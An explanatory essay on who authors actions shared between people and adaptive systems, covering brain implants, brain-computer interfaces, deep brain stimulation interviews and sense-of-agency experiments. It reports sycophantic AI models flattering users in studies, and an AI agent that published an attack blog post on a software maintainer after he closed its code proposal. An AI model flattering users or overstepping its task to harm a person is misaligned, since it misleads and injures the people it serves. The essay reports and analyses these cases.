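# Who Is the Author of an Action Produced Jointly by a Person and an Adaptive AI System

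## What a closed loop is and what "who did it" can mean

Some medical implants measure brain activity and respond with electrical pulses within seconds, without waiting for a decision from the patient or a doctor. Doctors use them to treat epilepsy, and researchers are testing them for Parkinson's disease, tremor and depression. Related devices, called brain-computer interfaces, turn brain activity into commands for a computer, a wheelchair or an artificial limb. When a person acts with either kind of device, the machine contributes to the action, and philosophers, doctors and lawyers have argued for more than a decade about whose action it is.

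The same question now arises for people who use AI without an implant. An AI assistant advises a person or helps them write and decide, and the person takes the final step. An AI agent carries out the steps itself on a person's instruction. In both cases the dispute is about authorship, the relation that makes an action a person's own, so that others can credit or blame them for it.

### The loop, step by step

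About a third of people with epilepsy still have seizures despite medication. Some of them receive responsive neurostimulation, in which surgeons place electrodes where the seizures begin and connect them to a small implanted stimulator. Feng, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset of chronic intracranial EEG of epilepsy patients via responsive neurostimulation system*, described how such a device works in eight patients at a hospital in Hangzhou.

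1. Measure. The electrodes pick up the voltage in the brain tissue around them, and the device samples it 200 times a second.
2. Interpret. Software adds up how far the voltage jumps from each reading to the next within a short sliding window: L = |x₂ − x₁| + |x₃ − x₂| + … Engineers call this sum the line length. Readings of 2, 3, 2, 3 give a line length of 3, while readings of 2, 9, 1, 8 give 22.
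3. Decide. The device compares L with a threshold that doctors chose for that patient. Anything above the threshold counts as a possible seizure.
4. Act. The device delivers pulses whose strength and duration the doctors fixed in advance.
5. Measure again. After a short pause the cycle resumes.

The device "decides" only in the sense that it compares two numbers. The bursts are brief, often around a tenth of a second. *Sleep disruption is not observed with brain‐responsive neurostimulation for epilepsy*, a study of patients with a similar American device, reports tens to thousands of them a day. Many are false alarms, because a device that must catch a seizure in its first seconds needs a sensitive setting. Feng and colleagues warn that the device fires far more often than their patients had seizures.

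This is a closed-loop device: it measures a state, adjusts its output to that state and measures again, with no human decision at each step. An open-loop device keeps the output a person set until a person changes it. Vagus nerve stimulation, another epilepsy treatment, can work either way with the same implant. Its usual programme is open-loop, sending a burst of about 30 seconds every five minutes whatever the patient's brain is doing (Piper and Tisdall, 2026, *Clinical trials of surgical neuromodulation therapies for epilepsy*). Patients can also trigger a burst with a magnet when they suspect a seizure. Newer models close the loop by starting a burst when they detect the racing heartbeat that can accompany a seizure. All these bursts stimulate the same nerve but differ in who or what starts them.

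A closed loop does not by itself make a treatment more effective. In the main trial of responsive stimulation, which is closed-loop, seizures fell by 37.9% with the device active and 17.3% with it implanted but inactive. For open-loop stimulation of the thalamus, a relay area deep in the brain, the figures were 40.4% and 14.5%. The trials enrolled different patients, so their results cannot be used to rank the two treatments, but they give no reason to assume that the closed loop works better.

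People still make decisions about a closed-loop device, but they make them earlier. Rainey and Erden (2020), in *Correcting the Brain?*, find this troubling. (They use "open loop" for devices that only record.) They point out that a driver who regrets setting out can turn the car round, whereas a closed-loop device keeps applying the conditions someone chose when calibrating it. Their worry fits a device that nobody retunes. The Hangzhou doctors changed thresholds and pulse settings at regular check-ups, after looking at the previous two weeks of seizures, but the earlier settings stayed in force between check-ups.

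An adaptive system changes its behaviour in response to data from the person using it. The seizure stimulator is adaptive only in a limited sense, because its output follows the patient's brain signal but the rule connecting the two stays the same until a doctor edits it. In *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026) expect future devices to use machine learning to revise such rules themselves.

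### Three ways into an action

The stimulator shows how a loop works but not how a machine can share in an action, because a seizure is not something a person does. A system can enter a human action at three points, and a single email can involve all of them. It can advise the person before they choose, complete an intention they have already formed, or change the motives behind their choice.

Suppose Nora promised to help her brother move house, forgot, and has an annoyed message from him in her inbox. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* describes an AI Inbox that ranks messages by signals such as how often the user writes to the sender. It therefore puts her brother's message at the top in the morning. Without the ranking, Nora might have found it three days later. The ranking is advice, since she still chooses whether to answer and what to say, although the software has influenced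 when she faces the choice. Neurofeedback devices similarly show people a reading of their own brain activity and let them decide how to use it.

Nora decides to apologise and offer her help next weekend. Gmail's Suggested Replies drafts a message in her usual style, and she changes a line and sends it. The system completes an intention she has already formed. A brain-computer interface that moves an artificial arm also completes an intention. Tesink and colleagues note that such systems may need the user to form an intention first, while stimulators that work wholly inside the skull generally need no mental participation.

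If Nora instead had no answer in mind and sent the first suggestion she saw, there was no intention for the software to complete, and the draft worked as advice that she took. The sent message would look the same in both cases. They differ only in what she had decided beforehand, and nobody else has a record of that.

Now suppose that the evening before, she had told a chatbot about the quarrel, and it had assured her that anyone so tired would have forgotten. She wakes up thinking that her brother overreacted and dictates a cool email. The drafting software accurately conveys what she dictated, so whatever went wrong happened before she formed her intention.

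Experimental evidence supports this last possibility. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own with an AI model over eight rounds. Some talked to a version that tended to endorse whatever they had done, about as often as commercial models do, and the others talked to a version that did not. On a seven-point scale, the first group rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an enlarged version in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants, and reached the same conclusion. Participants stated these intentions just after a chat, and nobody checked who later apologised.

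The effect may also be narrower than it first appears. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a preregistered study of 1,099 people in which one conversation with a flattering AI, compared with a neutral one, neither increased blame of the other person nor reduced attempts to see that person's side. The two findings are compatible, since Nora can think better of herself without thinking worse of her brother. But the evidence that flattery changes how people see themselves is stronger than the evidence that it changes how they see others.

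In every version so far, Nora pressed "send", but an AI agent can remove that step. Egbon (2026), in *Claude can help manage your email inbox*, warns users against letting Claude, Anthropic's AI system, send emails without their approval. If a user allows this, the email loop closes in the engineering sense, because software reads the inbox, ranks the messages, writes and sends emails, and reads the replies without a person deciding at each step.

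### Six questions in one

People who disagree about who did something are often answering different questions. The broadest question is who or what caused it. Nora, her brother, the chatbot, the ranking software and the engineers who built the software all helped cause the email. Being a cause implies very little on its own. Tesink and colleagues point out that lightning can set off an epileptic seizure without infringing anyone's rights.

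Psychology studies who *felt* that they did it. The sense of agency is the feeling of causing an action and its effects, and it can differ from agency, the actual capacity to act. Tesink and colleagues imagine a patient with Parkinson's disease whose implant improves her movement but leaves her feeling alienated from the device and less like the one who is acting. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) adapts to computers an earlier experiment with pairs of people, in which participants felt that they had caused what their partner did on command, but not always its effects.

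Writing also involves psychological ownership, the feeling that the words are one's own. Research summarised in *Vibe Interventions* (2026) suggests that people may claim authorship of AI-written text without having that feeling. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes a "ghostwriter" effect, in which the tool makes the text more fluent but the result feels like the system's work. It adds that ownership depends partly on how much the user directs and edits.

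"Who did it" can also mean whose intention the action carried out. On the standard philosophical theory, an event is a person's action if the person's intention caused it in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" excludes flukes. If someone intends to pull a trigger, and the thought frightens them so much that their finger shakes and fires the gun, the outcome matches the intention, but firing the gun was not their action. Delegating to software can produce a different mismatch. If Nora tells an AI agent to patch things up with her brother and it offers him her car, her instruction caused the offer, but she never intended it.

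The remaining questions concern what other people may demand afterwards. Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise or blame. Liability means being legally required to accept a penalty or pay for harm. The two can apply to different parties, as when a firm owes damages for a driver's accident although no manager did anything wrong. Accountability means being obliged to explain an outcome to someone who can impose consequences. Siegler (2026), in *Blame My AI Agent*, predicts a new excuse for the unanswered email: "I'm sorry, my AI agent didn't flag this for me." A person who says this accepts that they owe an explanation but disputes the blame.

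These answers differ in a case from February 2026. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. As Willison (2026) recounted that month, an account running on the AI agent software OpenClaw proposed a small code change, Shambaugh closed the proposal, and the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the operator's version of events in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had told the agent, named MJ Rathbun, to fix bugs in scientific software and blog about the work. The operator usually answered its questions in a few words, such as "respond how you want", and denied ordering the post or reading it before publication.

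If that account is true, software wrote and published the attack, and no human intended it. The operator still helped cause it by running the agent with a personality file that included an instruction not to stand down, but wrote about the post as something the agent had decided. The operator is also partly to blame for failing to supervise the agent and for leaving it running for six days after the post appeared. Nobody can make an anonymous person pay. The operator did give an explanation, and The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports an apology, but nobody could impose consequences, so the explanation fell short of accountability.

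Shambaugh could not verify any of this. He put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human had posed as an AI. If the operator directed or approved it, "who did it" has the same answer in most senses of the question. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a harm seems to call for blame but no one meets the conditions for it. The Rathbun case is probably not one, because the operator's neglect is blameworthy whether or not the operator directed or approved the attack. Tesink and colleagues argue that recognising a wrong can give people reason to stop it before anyone has assigned responsibility, and in this case that reason existed from the first day.

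### How far implants are a guide to AI

Closed-loop implants, like AI assistants and unlike most tools, work continuously, adjust to one person, and let the user see little of how they work. Doctors have followed patients with these implants for years. *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology* (Haag, Starke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 66 clinical studies of closed-loop systems, the largest with 436 participants. Patients have also described their experience of control in interviews, and researchers are only beginning to collect such reports from users of AI assistants.

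The clinical record contains less about authorship than its size suggests. Only one of the 66 studies included a dedicated ethical assessment, and none examined how the device affected a patient's identity. Much of the patient data also comes from seizure stimulators, which are the implants least like a modern AI system because anyone can check a line length by hand. When Rainey and Erden, or Tesink and colleagues, worry that neither doctor nor patient can tell why a device acted, they mainly have machine-learning devices in mind, and there is much less experience with those.

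The comparison is weakest on how each system affects a person, because an implant acts on tissue and an AI assistant works mostly through words. Tesink and colleagues summarise the views of several defenders of a right to mental integrity, who object in particular to interference by physical or non-rational means, which gives the person nothing to agree or disagree with. Nora can ask the chatbot for its reasons, notice that she has told it only her side, or ring a friend.

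How much this protects her is an open question. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues could weigh what the AI told them, but they rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality than the franker ones. Weighing advice helps only someone who can tell a good adviser from an agreeable one. An agent that sends mail without approval gives its user no chance to weigh the message first, so in that respect it is closer to an artificial arm than to an adviser. Implants have a narrow task and a doctor who reviews the settings every few weeks, protections that a general-purpose assistant usually lacks.

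## What people with brain implants say about control

Researchers have interviewed people whose implants warn them of seizures, people who steer a cursor or a robotic arm with their brain activity, and people whose implants stimulate the brain. Some use "control" to mean control over their daily lives, others control over what the device does next, and others control over its settings. A patient can gain one kind of control and give up another, so it matters which kind the interviewer asked about.

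### A device that gives warnings

Epilepsy makes it hard to plan, because someone who may have a seizure at any moment has to think twice about taking a bath, using a hot oven or playing cricket. An Australian trial tested an implant meant to help with this. Surgeons placed electrodes on the surface of the brain in fifteen people whose seizures had persisted despite medication, and connected the electrodes to a transmitter under the collarbone. Software tuned to each patient's recordings monitored for activity that tends to precede a seizure, and a hand-held unit signalled the result with lights and beeps. The implant only provided this information, and the patient always decided whether to take a pill, find a safe place or carry on.

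*Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with six of the fifteen patients, five in person and one by email. Four felt more in control. A warning does not stop a seizure, and these patients mostly described the freedom to plan. One could get on with activities such as cricket, and another could bake and shower safely and make decisions without worrying about what might happen. A fifth patient ignored the signals and "kept on doing my own thing".

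Patient 3 had the opposite experience. Because the unit was "always beeping and always red", she felt she had no control over what she was going to do. She had had seizures since she was sixteen and had coped partly by pretending they did not exist, which the beeping made impossible. She became depressed, as she had been before the trial. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that the warnings clashed with her picture of herself. Until more is known, they would allow doctors to withhold such implants from people whose illness already troubles their self-image. A simpler explanation is that a light that is nearly always red gives a person little to plan around, whatever she thinks of her illness. The interviews alone cannot show which explanation is right.

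Patient 6 found the device "like an alien at first", then like a teddy bear, and in the end "it was me, it became me". Gilbert and colleagues take her to have absorbed it into her sense of self. Her words describe a feeling and are a poor guide to authorship. When she decided to bake, the decision was hers whether or not the device felt like part of her, since the device's forecast only gave her a reason. She also said that nothing could stop her. The researchers treat this as a distorted view of her abilities, though they grant that they cannot judge from interviews how accurate such views are. Rita Leggett, who had the same type of implant, found it traumatic to give hers up against her wishes after the manufacturer went bankrupt, according to a BMJ blog post.

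In *The Effects of Closed-Loop Brain Implants on Autonomy and Deliberation*, Gilbert, O'Brien and Cook (2018) used the same trial to ask what patients risk by staying "in the decisional loop". A forecast lets patients choose a response in advance, but it also obliges them to deal with every warning. The researchers note that future versions could release a drug automatically instead. Patient 3 might have been happier with a device that worked silently, but Patient 6 would have lost decisions she valued. Some people with epilepsy also get a natural warning, called an aura, which for one patient took the form of Kermit the Frog. An aura warns the patient just as the device's red light does, yet few people would think of it as outside advice.

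The seizure forecaster is the closest of these implants to an AI assistant, because it informs a person who then acts. But a patient finds out fairly soon whether a seizure followed the warning, and can adjust their trust accordingly. Nora has no similar way to learn whether a chatbot was right to take her side against her brother.

### Turning an intention into output

A brain-computer interface (BCI) gives its user something closer to an action. For *What is it like to use a BCI?* (2020), Kögel, Jox and Friedrich interviewed nine people aged 24 to 77, all with paralysis or other conditions that impair movement. Some concentrated on a letter or icon on a screen, and the system detected which one. Others imagined moving a part of the body, and software translated the brain signal into a command. Only two, called Neil and Nicole in the paper, had electrodes in the brain, and both controlled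 a robotic arm. The rest wore sensors on the head, and one of them never got the system to work.

All eight who succeeded felt that they were the ones acting. Kögel and colleagues connect this feeling with a match between the output and what the user had in mind, and with the everyday view of a computer as a tool that does nothing until someone uses it. The match did not have to be perfect. Walter estimated that the system carried out his command about 95% of the time, and he considered himself the one acting in the other 5% too. Nicole said that around her second day of training she stopped talking about moving the robotic arm and began to say "I moved my arm".

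Participants agreed less about failures. Walter got cross with himself for not concentrating properly. Wolfgang reasoned that the computer could not help it, so he must be at fault. Yet when he recalled a day of construction noise outside, he spoke of errors that had occurred, and another time he suspected poor measurement or too little time. Neil mentioned his own tiredness, but also weak programming and overheating robots. Nicole said her brain was doing its part, so the technicians usually had to work out what was wrong with the training, hardware or software.

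Kögel and colleagues noticed that users tended to say "I did" about successes and "there was a wrong command" about failures. They suggest that users may overestimate their control, taking credit for successes but not failures, or may lack settled words for a new kind of tool. They also suggest that people and advanced devices are so intertwined that nobody can tell their contributions apart, and that "distributed agency" may be a better description.

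That last step goes beyond the interviews. A user who does not know whether a failure came from wandering attention or a bad sensor is uncertain about the cause, but there may still be a definite cause, and Nicole's technicians looked for one. Experience may also matter. Walter and Wolfgang, who were the quickest to blame themselves, had each used a BCI three times, while Neil had done more than 50 sessions and Nicole more than 100. Four people are too few to establish a pattern, but long practice might plausibly teach users what the machine tends to get wrong.

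BCI users also had to control their reactions to errors because a BCI, unlike a keyboard, can be affected by its user's state of mind. Rudi, who competed in BCI races, found that anger at a wrong command changed his brain signal and could spoil the next command. He concluded that a user had to be "dead inside". Robert found that if he wondered why a command had failed, the next one failed too.

The newest work on implanted systems, *The Psychological Impacts of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces on Human Agency and Autonomy* (Gilbert, 2025), describes a single quadriplegic patient who had taken part in a clinical trial. The patient reported empowerment and a profound sense of integration with the device, but also tensions over autonomy and agency.

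The feeling of control weakens when decoding is poor. In *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces*, Tarara, Przybył and colleagues (2025) gave seven volunteers aged 21 to 26 a consumer headset that reads brain activity through the scalp. The volunteers tried to play a short tune by imagining that they were moving a hand or the tongue, or bending sideways, with each imagined movement standing for one of five piano keys. The software picked the right key between 17% and 36% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing.

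All seven participants reported only partial or low control. Three felt in control only when the feedback was positive. One called themselves "probably the trigger" but believed their thoughts did not fully determine which key sounded. Two reported some control even though the software did no better than chance for them. The researchers say their interview was too limited to explore the sense of agency in depth, so this is only weak evidence that people can feel some control over output that hardly depends on them. Laboratory experiments can test this better because they deliberately vary how closely the outcome matches the intention.

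These findings apply most easily to software that carries out a definite instruction. The BCI users knew which letter or key they wanted before the machine produced one, so they could recognise a mistake. Someone who sends the first suggested reply, as Nora might, has no reply already in mind to compare it with.

### Implants that stimulate the brain

*Closed-Loop Neuromodulation and Self-Perception in Clinical Treatment of Refractory Epilepsy* reports a two-year study of 12 users of the responsive seizure stimulator and their caregivers at one American medical centre, based on interviews and observation of clinic visits. Patients and caregivers generally did not attribute any change in personality or self-perception to the device, but patients' understanding of their illness did change. The implant stores recordings, and looking at them together gave patients and doctors a shared vocabulary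 for talking about epilepsy.

The result is reassuring, but this device gives patients little reason to wonder whether an action is theirs or the implant's. Stopping a seizure takes no decision away from them, and in some of the trials that Haag and colleagues reviewed, patients did not notice the system working. According to Medical Xpress' *Epilepsy brain implant does not transform patients' sense of self* (2021), the researchers who ran the 12-patient study also pointed out that future devices for psychiatric disorders might aim specifically at changing personality and behaviour.

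Haag and colleagues cite a larger, long-term study of the stimulator in which 9.8% of participants had suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Most of those who did had a history of depression. In a controlled trial, such events were no more common with the stimulator on than with it off, so they may well have had other causes. Still, a dozen interviews are too few to rule out effects that occur in one patient in ten or fewer.

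The most systematic evidence on control comes from deep brain stimulation (DBS), in which an open-loop device sends electrical pulses through electrodes implanted deep in the brain. Doctors use it to treat the tremor, stiffness and slowness of Parkinson's disease. A clinic programs the settings, and patients can do little more than switch the stimulator on or off and check its battery. In *Changes in Patients’ Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021) interviewed 52 patients before surgery and those who remained in the study three and six months after it. Each time, patients rated from 0 to 10 how much control they felt they had over their lives, with zero standing for the control of someone in a coma, and how much control they wanted over the stimulator's settings.

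The researchers expected both scores to rise. Felt control over life did rise, but the wish to control the stimulator fell. For the 39 patients with complete recordings, the interviews show the same shift:

| Share of patients who gave reasons for wanting | Before surgery | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main control of the settings | 49% | 51% | 31% |
| Control shared with the clinic | 46% | 33% | 49% |
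| No control of the settings | 54% | 59% | 77% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because many patients gave reasons on several sides. Before surgery, a patient could want to control their own body and also fear breaking the device. Later, more patients were content to leave programming to the staff. "That's their job, not mine," one said. Patients whose sense of control increased most tended to lose more of their desire to operate the device, but the correlation was weak (−0.31). Neither change correlated with the improvement in their movement symptoms. Patients mentioned both trust in the staff and a better understanding of how hard programming is, and either or both may explain the shift.

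People with psychiatric conditions gave similar answers about closed-loop DBS, which they did not yet have. Merner and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Klein and colleagues spoke to 15 people with open-loop DBS for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Most were uncomfortable with having sole or primary control of closed-loop stimulation and preferred to leave it to the clinical team.

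These patients gave control to clinicians, whom they saw regularly and who asked how they felt before changing anything. Their experience doesn't show that people will happily give up control to any system that works, such as an AI agent that handles their email. One patient described a partnership in which the programmer knew the technology but not how the patient felt. Users have no such partnership with an AI agent that sends messages without asking them anything first.

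### Doubts about whose feelings they are

DBS for psychiatric disorders acts on mood and motivation, and patients' answers about it are more varied. *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology* (Starke, Basaran Akmazoglu and colleagues, 2024) summarises interviews with 18 OCD patients, some of whom described becoming more confident, easy-going or assertive. One said the stimulation had changed their musical taste from the Rolling Stones and the Beatles to Johnny Cash. Some patients felt they had returned to their real selves. Others went through an existential crisis when they were suddenly free of the rituals that had filled their days. A few found their increased libido excessive.

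Merner, Kostick-Quenet and colleagues (2023), in *Participant perceptions of changes in psychosocial domains*, note that people may feel less authentic after deep brain stimulation because they are unsure whether their moods and actions are their own or caused by the device. Thomson, Segrave and colleagues (2020), in *He's Back so I'm Not Alone*, heard about good and bad personality changes in Parkinson's patients, which some participants but not all attributed to the stimulation. The disease and the drugs for it can also change personality, and doctors often alter the drug doses after surgery, so an interview cannot settle whether the stimulation caused a change.

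Closed-loop stimulators, which adjust themselves, might deepen the doubt. In *Staying in the Loop*, Goering, Klein and colleagues worry that these devices may take the person "out of the loop" in parts of life where conscious control seems central to being an agent. They are most concerned about psychiatry, where the device adjusts how someone feels.

The 2023 study by Merner and colleagues comes closest to testing that worry. It covered 21 people from five trials of adaptive (closed-loop) DBS who had Parkinson's, tremor, OCD, Tourette's syndrome or dystonia, a disorder of muscle contractions. Interviewers from outside the clinics spoke to them before treatment and about six months after surgery. Ten described more confidence or a greater sense of agency, and none regretted the operation. Seventeen had no concerns about a device that changes its stimulation automatically. Of the other four,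 two wanted to be able to switch it off in case of sudden side effects, and two thought they reacted too strongly to changes in stimulation to be good candidates. Nobody complained of feeling like a robot, a fear that often appears in the ethical literature.

Some participants, however, had not yet received the adaptive mode when they answered, so their lack of concern was based on expectation rather than experience. The study does not give separate figures for those who had used it.

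One participant with tremor found that thinking about their hands, or merely paying attention to them, switched the stimulation on. Presumably the brain signal the device used as its cue changed with attention as well as with movement. The participant caused the stimulation without intending to, much as Rudi's anger could cause a wrong command, and the trial team was trying to fix the problem. On another occasion, a change of settings during a study visit briefly turned the stimulation up so high that the participant lost control of their body and felt as if they were having a stroke, which they attributed to a mistake with the settings. The worst loss of control that anyone in the study described therefore came, as far as the participant could tell, from a person adjusting the device rather than from the device adjusting itself.

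### Who is missing from the interviews

Adaptive DBS has since moved beyond trials. The US regulator approved Medtronic's system in February 2025, according to Jones in the American Parkinson Disease Association's *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation*. Published accounts from its users mostly concern symptoms. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* covers eight patients' clinical outcomes and how to program the device. In The Washington Post's *An AI-enhanced treatment has reduced Parkinson's symptoms for some people*, one patient said that his tremor had gone and that he had cut his pills from five or six a day to one. Nobody seems to have published an interview study in 2025 or 2026 that asks daily users of adaptive DBS whether they feel in control of what they do.

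Of the 36 older interview studies that Starke and colleagues reviewed, 26 concerned DBS and 19 concerned Parkinson's patients, while four each covered OCD and depression. All took place in Western countries, none followed patients for more than a year, and evidence on closed-loop devices that use AI was only beginning to appear. Two studies from 2025 broaden this evidence slightly. Spagnolo and Spitale (2025) compared Parkinson's patients after short, medium and long periods of DBS. *Lived experiences, depression, and quality of life in Korean women* reports interviews with 12 women with Parkinson's, whose implants had been in place for almost six years on average. One of the main themes was anxiety about the device turning off, a loss of control that patients notice only once they depend on the device.

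Researchers running clinical trials, which enrol far more people, have rarely asked participants about control. Haag and colleagues found that only 15 of their 66 closed-loop studies measured quality of life after treatment. Patients or relatives supplied reports in 41 of the studies, mainly about seizures, side effects and how well patients tolerated the system. One team said it had no data on whether patients could tell when stimulation was happening. The ethical debate has produced little data either. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* covers 77 papers on DBS and related treatments. Of these, 65 were opinion pieces, literature reviews or similar, ten were interview studies and two contained quantitative data.

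Recruitment affects how widely each result applies. For the 2021 study, Merner and colleagues approached every patient due for DBS at their centre over two years, and 52 of 59 agreed, so the sample is unlikely to consist mainly of enthusiasts. But that study examined an open-loop device. The seizure-warning interviews concern a device much more like an AI assistant, but nobody knows what the nine implanted patients who were not interviewed would have said. All the implanted patients had volunteered for experimental brain surgery, which most people with epilepsy never do. Gilbert and colleagues' interview guide also suggested asking whether patients agreed that the device "has changed who I am", which may invite a more dramatic answer than a neutral question would.

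People can also be wrong about themselves. In *Triple perspective*, 25 Parkinson's patients, their caregivers and their neurologists showed moderate to good agreement on how much deep brain stimulation (DBS) had helped. That supports trusting patients' reports of benefit, which other people can see. It is harder for anyone else to check whether a choice was the patient's own, and the patient may judge it differently later. Starke and colleagues mention a patient who developed a compulsion to shop after DBS and only later described it as "ridiculous".

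## Why an action feels like one's own

Interviews rarely show how much of an action came from the patient and how much from the device. In a laboratory, researchers can control both contributions. They can make a robotic hand follow a volunteer's command, go against it, or move without one, and then ask whether the movement felt like the volunteer's own.

People often treat the feeling that an action is one's own as evidence of authorship. Bonuomo, Perrotta and colleagues (2025) note in *Neurostimulation and Sense of Agency* that the law may not hold people responsible for acts over which they experienced no agency.

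### Prediction or inference

According to the comparator model, when someone reaches out and flips a light switch, the brain sends a command to the muscles and keeps a copy of it, called an efference copy. The brain uses the copy to predict what the movement will look and feel like, and compares this prediction with feedback from the eyes, skin and joints. If they match, the person has a background sense of having flipped the switch. If the light comes on a second late, or the arm drifts sideways, the mismatch weakens that sense. The brain also uses the mismatch to improve its next prediction, according to *Modified sensory feedback enhances the sense of agency during continuous body movements*.

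The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed instead that people infer their own authorship from the circumstances, much as an onlooker would. *Preemptive Action* (Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes, 2019) lists his three conditions. The thought of the action must come just before the action (priority), the outcome must fit the thought (consistency), and nothing else may seem to have caused the action (exclusivity).

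Wegner and two colleagues tested the idea by having participants wear a smock with their arms hanging at their sides. An experimenter stood behind each participant and reached through the sleeves, so that the experimenter's arms appeared where the participant's should have been. Participants reported some control over these arms, particularly when they heard instructions for each movement in advance. The comparator model does not easily explain this result, because the participants had sent no command to the arms they were watching.

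Which of the two explanations is correct affects how reliably the feeling indicates who acted. The brain produces an efference copy only when it issues a command, so a feeling based on that copy would carry information from the brain's own command about who acted. A feeling based on inference can be wrong whenever a thought and an event happen to coincide. Haggard (2005), in *Conscious intention and motor cognition*, argued that the sense of agency comes from the brain's predictions about movement and "not merely from retrospective inference".

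Many researchers now combine prediction and inference to explain why an action feels like one's own. *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency* (Caspar, De Beir and colleagues, 2021) describes the cue integration theory alongside the comparator model. According to cue integration, the brain draws on whatever evidence is available, such as the command, the sight of the movement and sensations from the limb, so the mix would differ from one action to another. When Nora presses "send", her brain can predict the click of the key. It cannot predict in the same way how an AI agent will word an email, so any feeling she has of being behind that wording probably rests on inference.

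### Ratings and the shrinking interval

The simplest way to measure the feeling that an action is one's own is to ask participants to rate it after each movement, often from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it"). These ratings have known weaknesses. Nagai, Matsui and colleagues (2024) point out in *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding* that healthy people sometimes claim to have caused results that differ greatly from what they did, and that they claim good results more readily than bad ones.

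Psychologists therefore also use an indirect measure called intentional binding, in which an action and its effect seem closer together in time than they were. Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002), in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, asked nine volunteers to watch a clock hand that went round every 2.56 seconds. The volunteers pressed a key whenever they liked and reported where the hand had been at that moment. In other trials a magnetic pulse over the brain's motor area made a finger twitch, or a pulse elsewhere on the head produced only a click. The researchers then repeated everything with a tone 250 milliseconds (ms) after each event. Adding the tone shifted the reported times as follows:

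| First event | Its perceived time | Perceived time of the tone | Change in the perceived gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier | 61 ms shorter |
| Twitch from a magnetic pulse | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later | 58 ms longer |
| Click only | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier | almost none |

People perceived a key press they chose to make and the tone that followed it as closer together in time than they were, and a forced twitch and its tone as further apart. The effect faded quickly as the delay before the tone grew. In a second experiment with 12 students, the perceived time of the tone shifted by 97 ms when it came 250 ms after the press, but by only 11 ms when it came 650 ms after. Haggard and colleagues concluded that the brain has a specific process for tying intentional actions to their effects. In many later experiments, people estimate the gap directly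 instead of reporting times from a clock.

Researchers disagree about what the shrinkage means. If it came from the comparator, it should grow when a person can predict exactly which effect an action will have. Desantis, Hughes and Waszak (2012), in *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action*, found that it did not. *To Bind or Not to Bind?* describes experiments by Buehner in which people placed an event earlier whenever they understood what caused it, even when the cause was mechanical. Binding would then reflect a belief about cause and effect, with one's own actions as a special case. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* attributes much of the apparent link between binding and intention to flawed comparisons, and cites newer experiments that found similar binding without any intended action. By contrast, *A Psychophysical Window onto the Subjective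 Experience of Compulsion* argues that binding needs both causation and intention.

Intentional binding may also have a more ordinary explanation. Wolpe, Haggard and colleagues (2013), in *Cue integration and the perception of action in intentional binding*, tested the proposal that the perceived time of each event is a weighted average of the available cues. On this proposal, when a tone is hard to place in time, the brain relies more on the time of the key press, so the tone seems closer to the press.

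The experiment by Nagai and colleagues shows that the measure may prove little on its own. They had 48 volunteers press a switch themselves, have a finger flexed by electrical pulses to the forearm, or feel only a tingle. The tone that followed seemed earlier in every case, by 86 ms, 57 ms and 72 ms respectively, although a tingle is not something a person does. Only the perceived time of the first event helped distinguish the conditions, shifting by 36 ms for a voluntary press and by 13 and 15 ms in the other two conditions. Even this evidence is thin, because the researchers tested each shift against zero but did not compare the shifts with one another, and the shift for forced movements narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.0503).

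Attempts to change binding by stimulating the brain have also been disappointing. Bonuomo and colleagues passed weak currents through the scalp in three experiments, one of which repeated an earlier successful study, and found no effect. Each experiment had only 14 or 15 participants, so they could easily have missed a small effect. Current evidence suggests that binding is a fairly good sign that a person connects two events, but a weak sign that the person felt like the one acting.

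### Sharing a movement with a machine

Caspar and colleagues compared volunteers' own hands with a robotic hand they controlled through a brain-computer interface worn on the scalp. When the volunteers imagined moving their right hand, the robotic hand pressed a key, and a tone followed after a variable delay. The volunteers estimated the delay and rated from 0 to 10 the extent to which the hand had moved by their own will.

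For the 27 people in the first study, the estimates did not differ on average from those they gave when they pressed the key themselves, and a statistical comparison favoured "no difference" by about five to one. However, the gap seemed shorter with the person's own hand after the shortest delay (210 ms against 290 ms) and longer after the longest delay. As the researchers acknowledge, the study had no condition in which the hand moved regardless of the volunteer, so equal average estimates could mean either that both hands produced a strong sense of agency or that the test could not detect a difference.

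The ratings are more informative. People whose brain signals the software read more accurately felt more in control, although nobody had told them their accuracy scores. A second study trained 30 people over two days and found the same link, though accuracy averaged only 59% on the first day and 62% on the second, when guessing would give 50%. On individual trials, higher felt control went with shorter time estimates, but the correlation was only −0.11. Each measure accounted for about 1% of the variation in the other, so the two do not capture the same thing.

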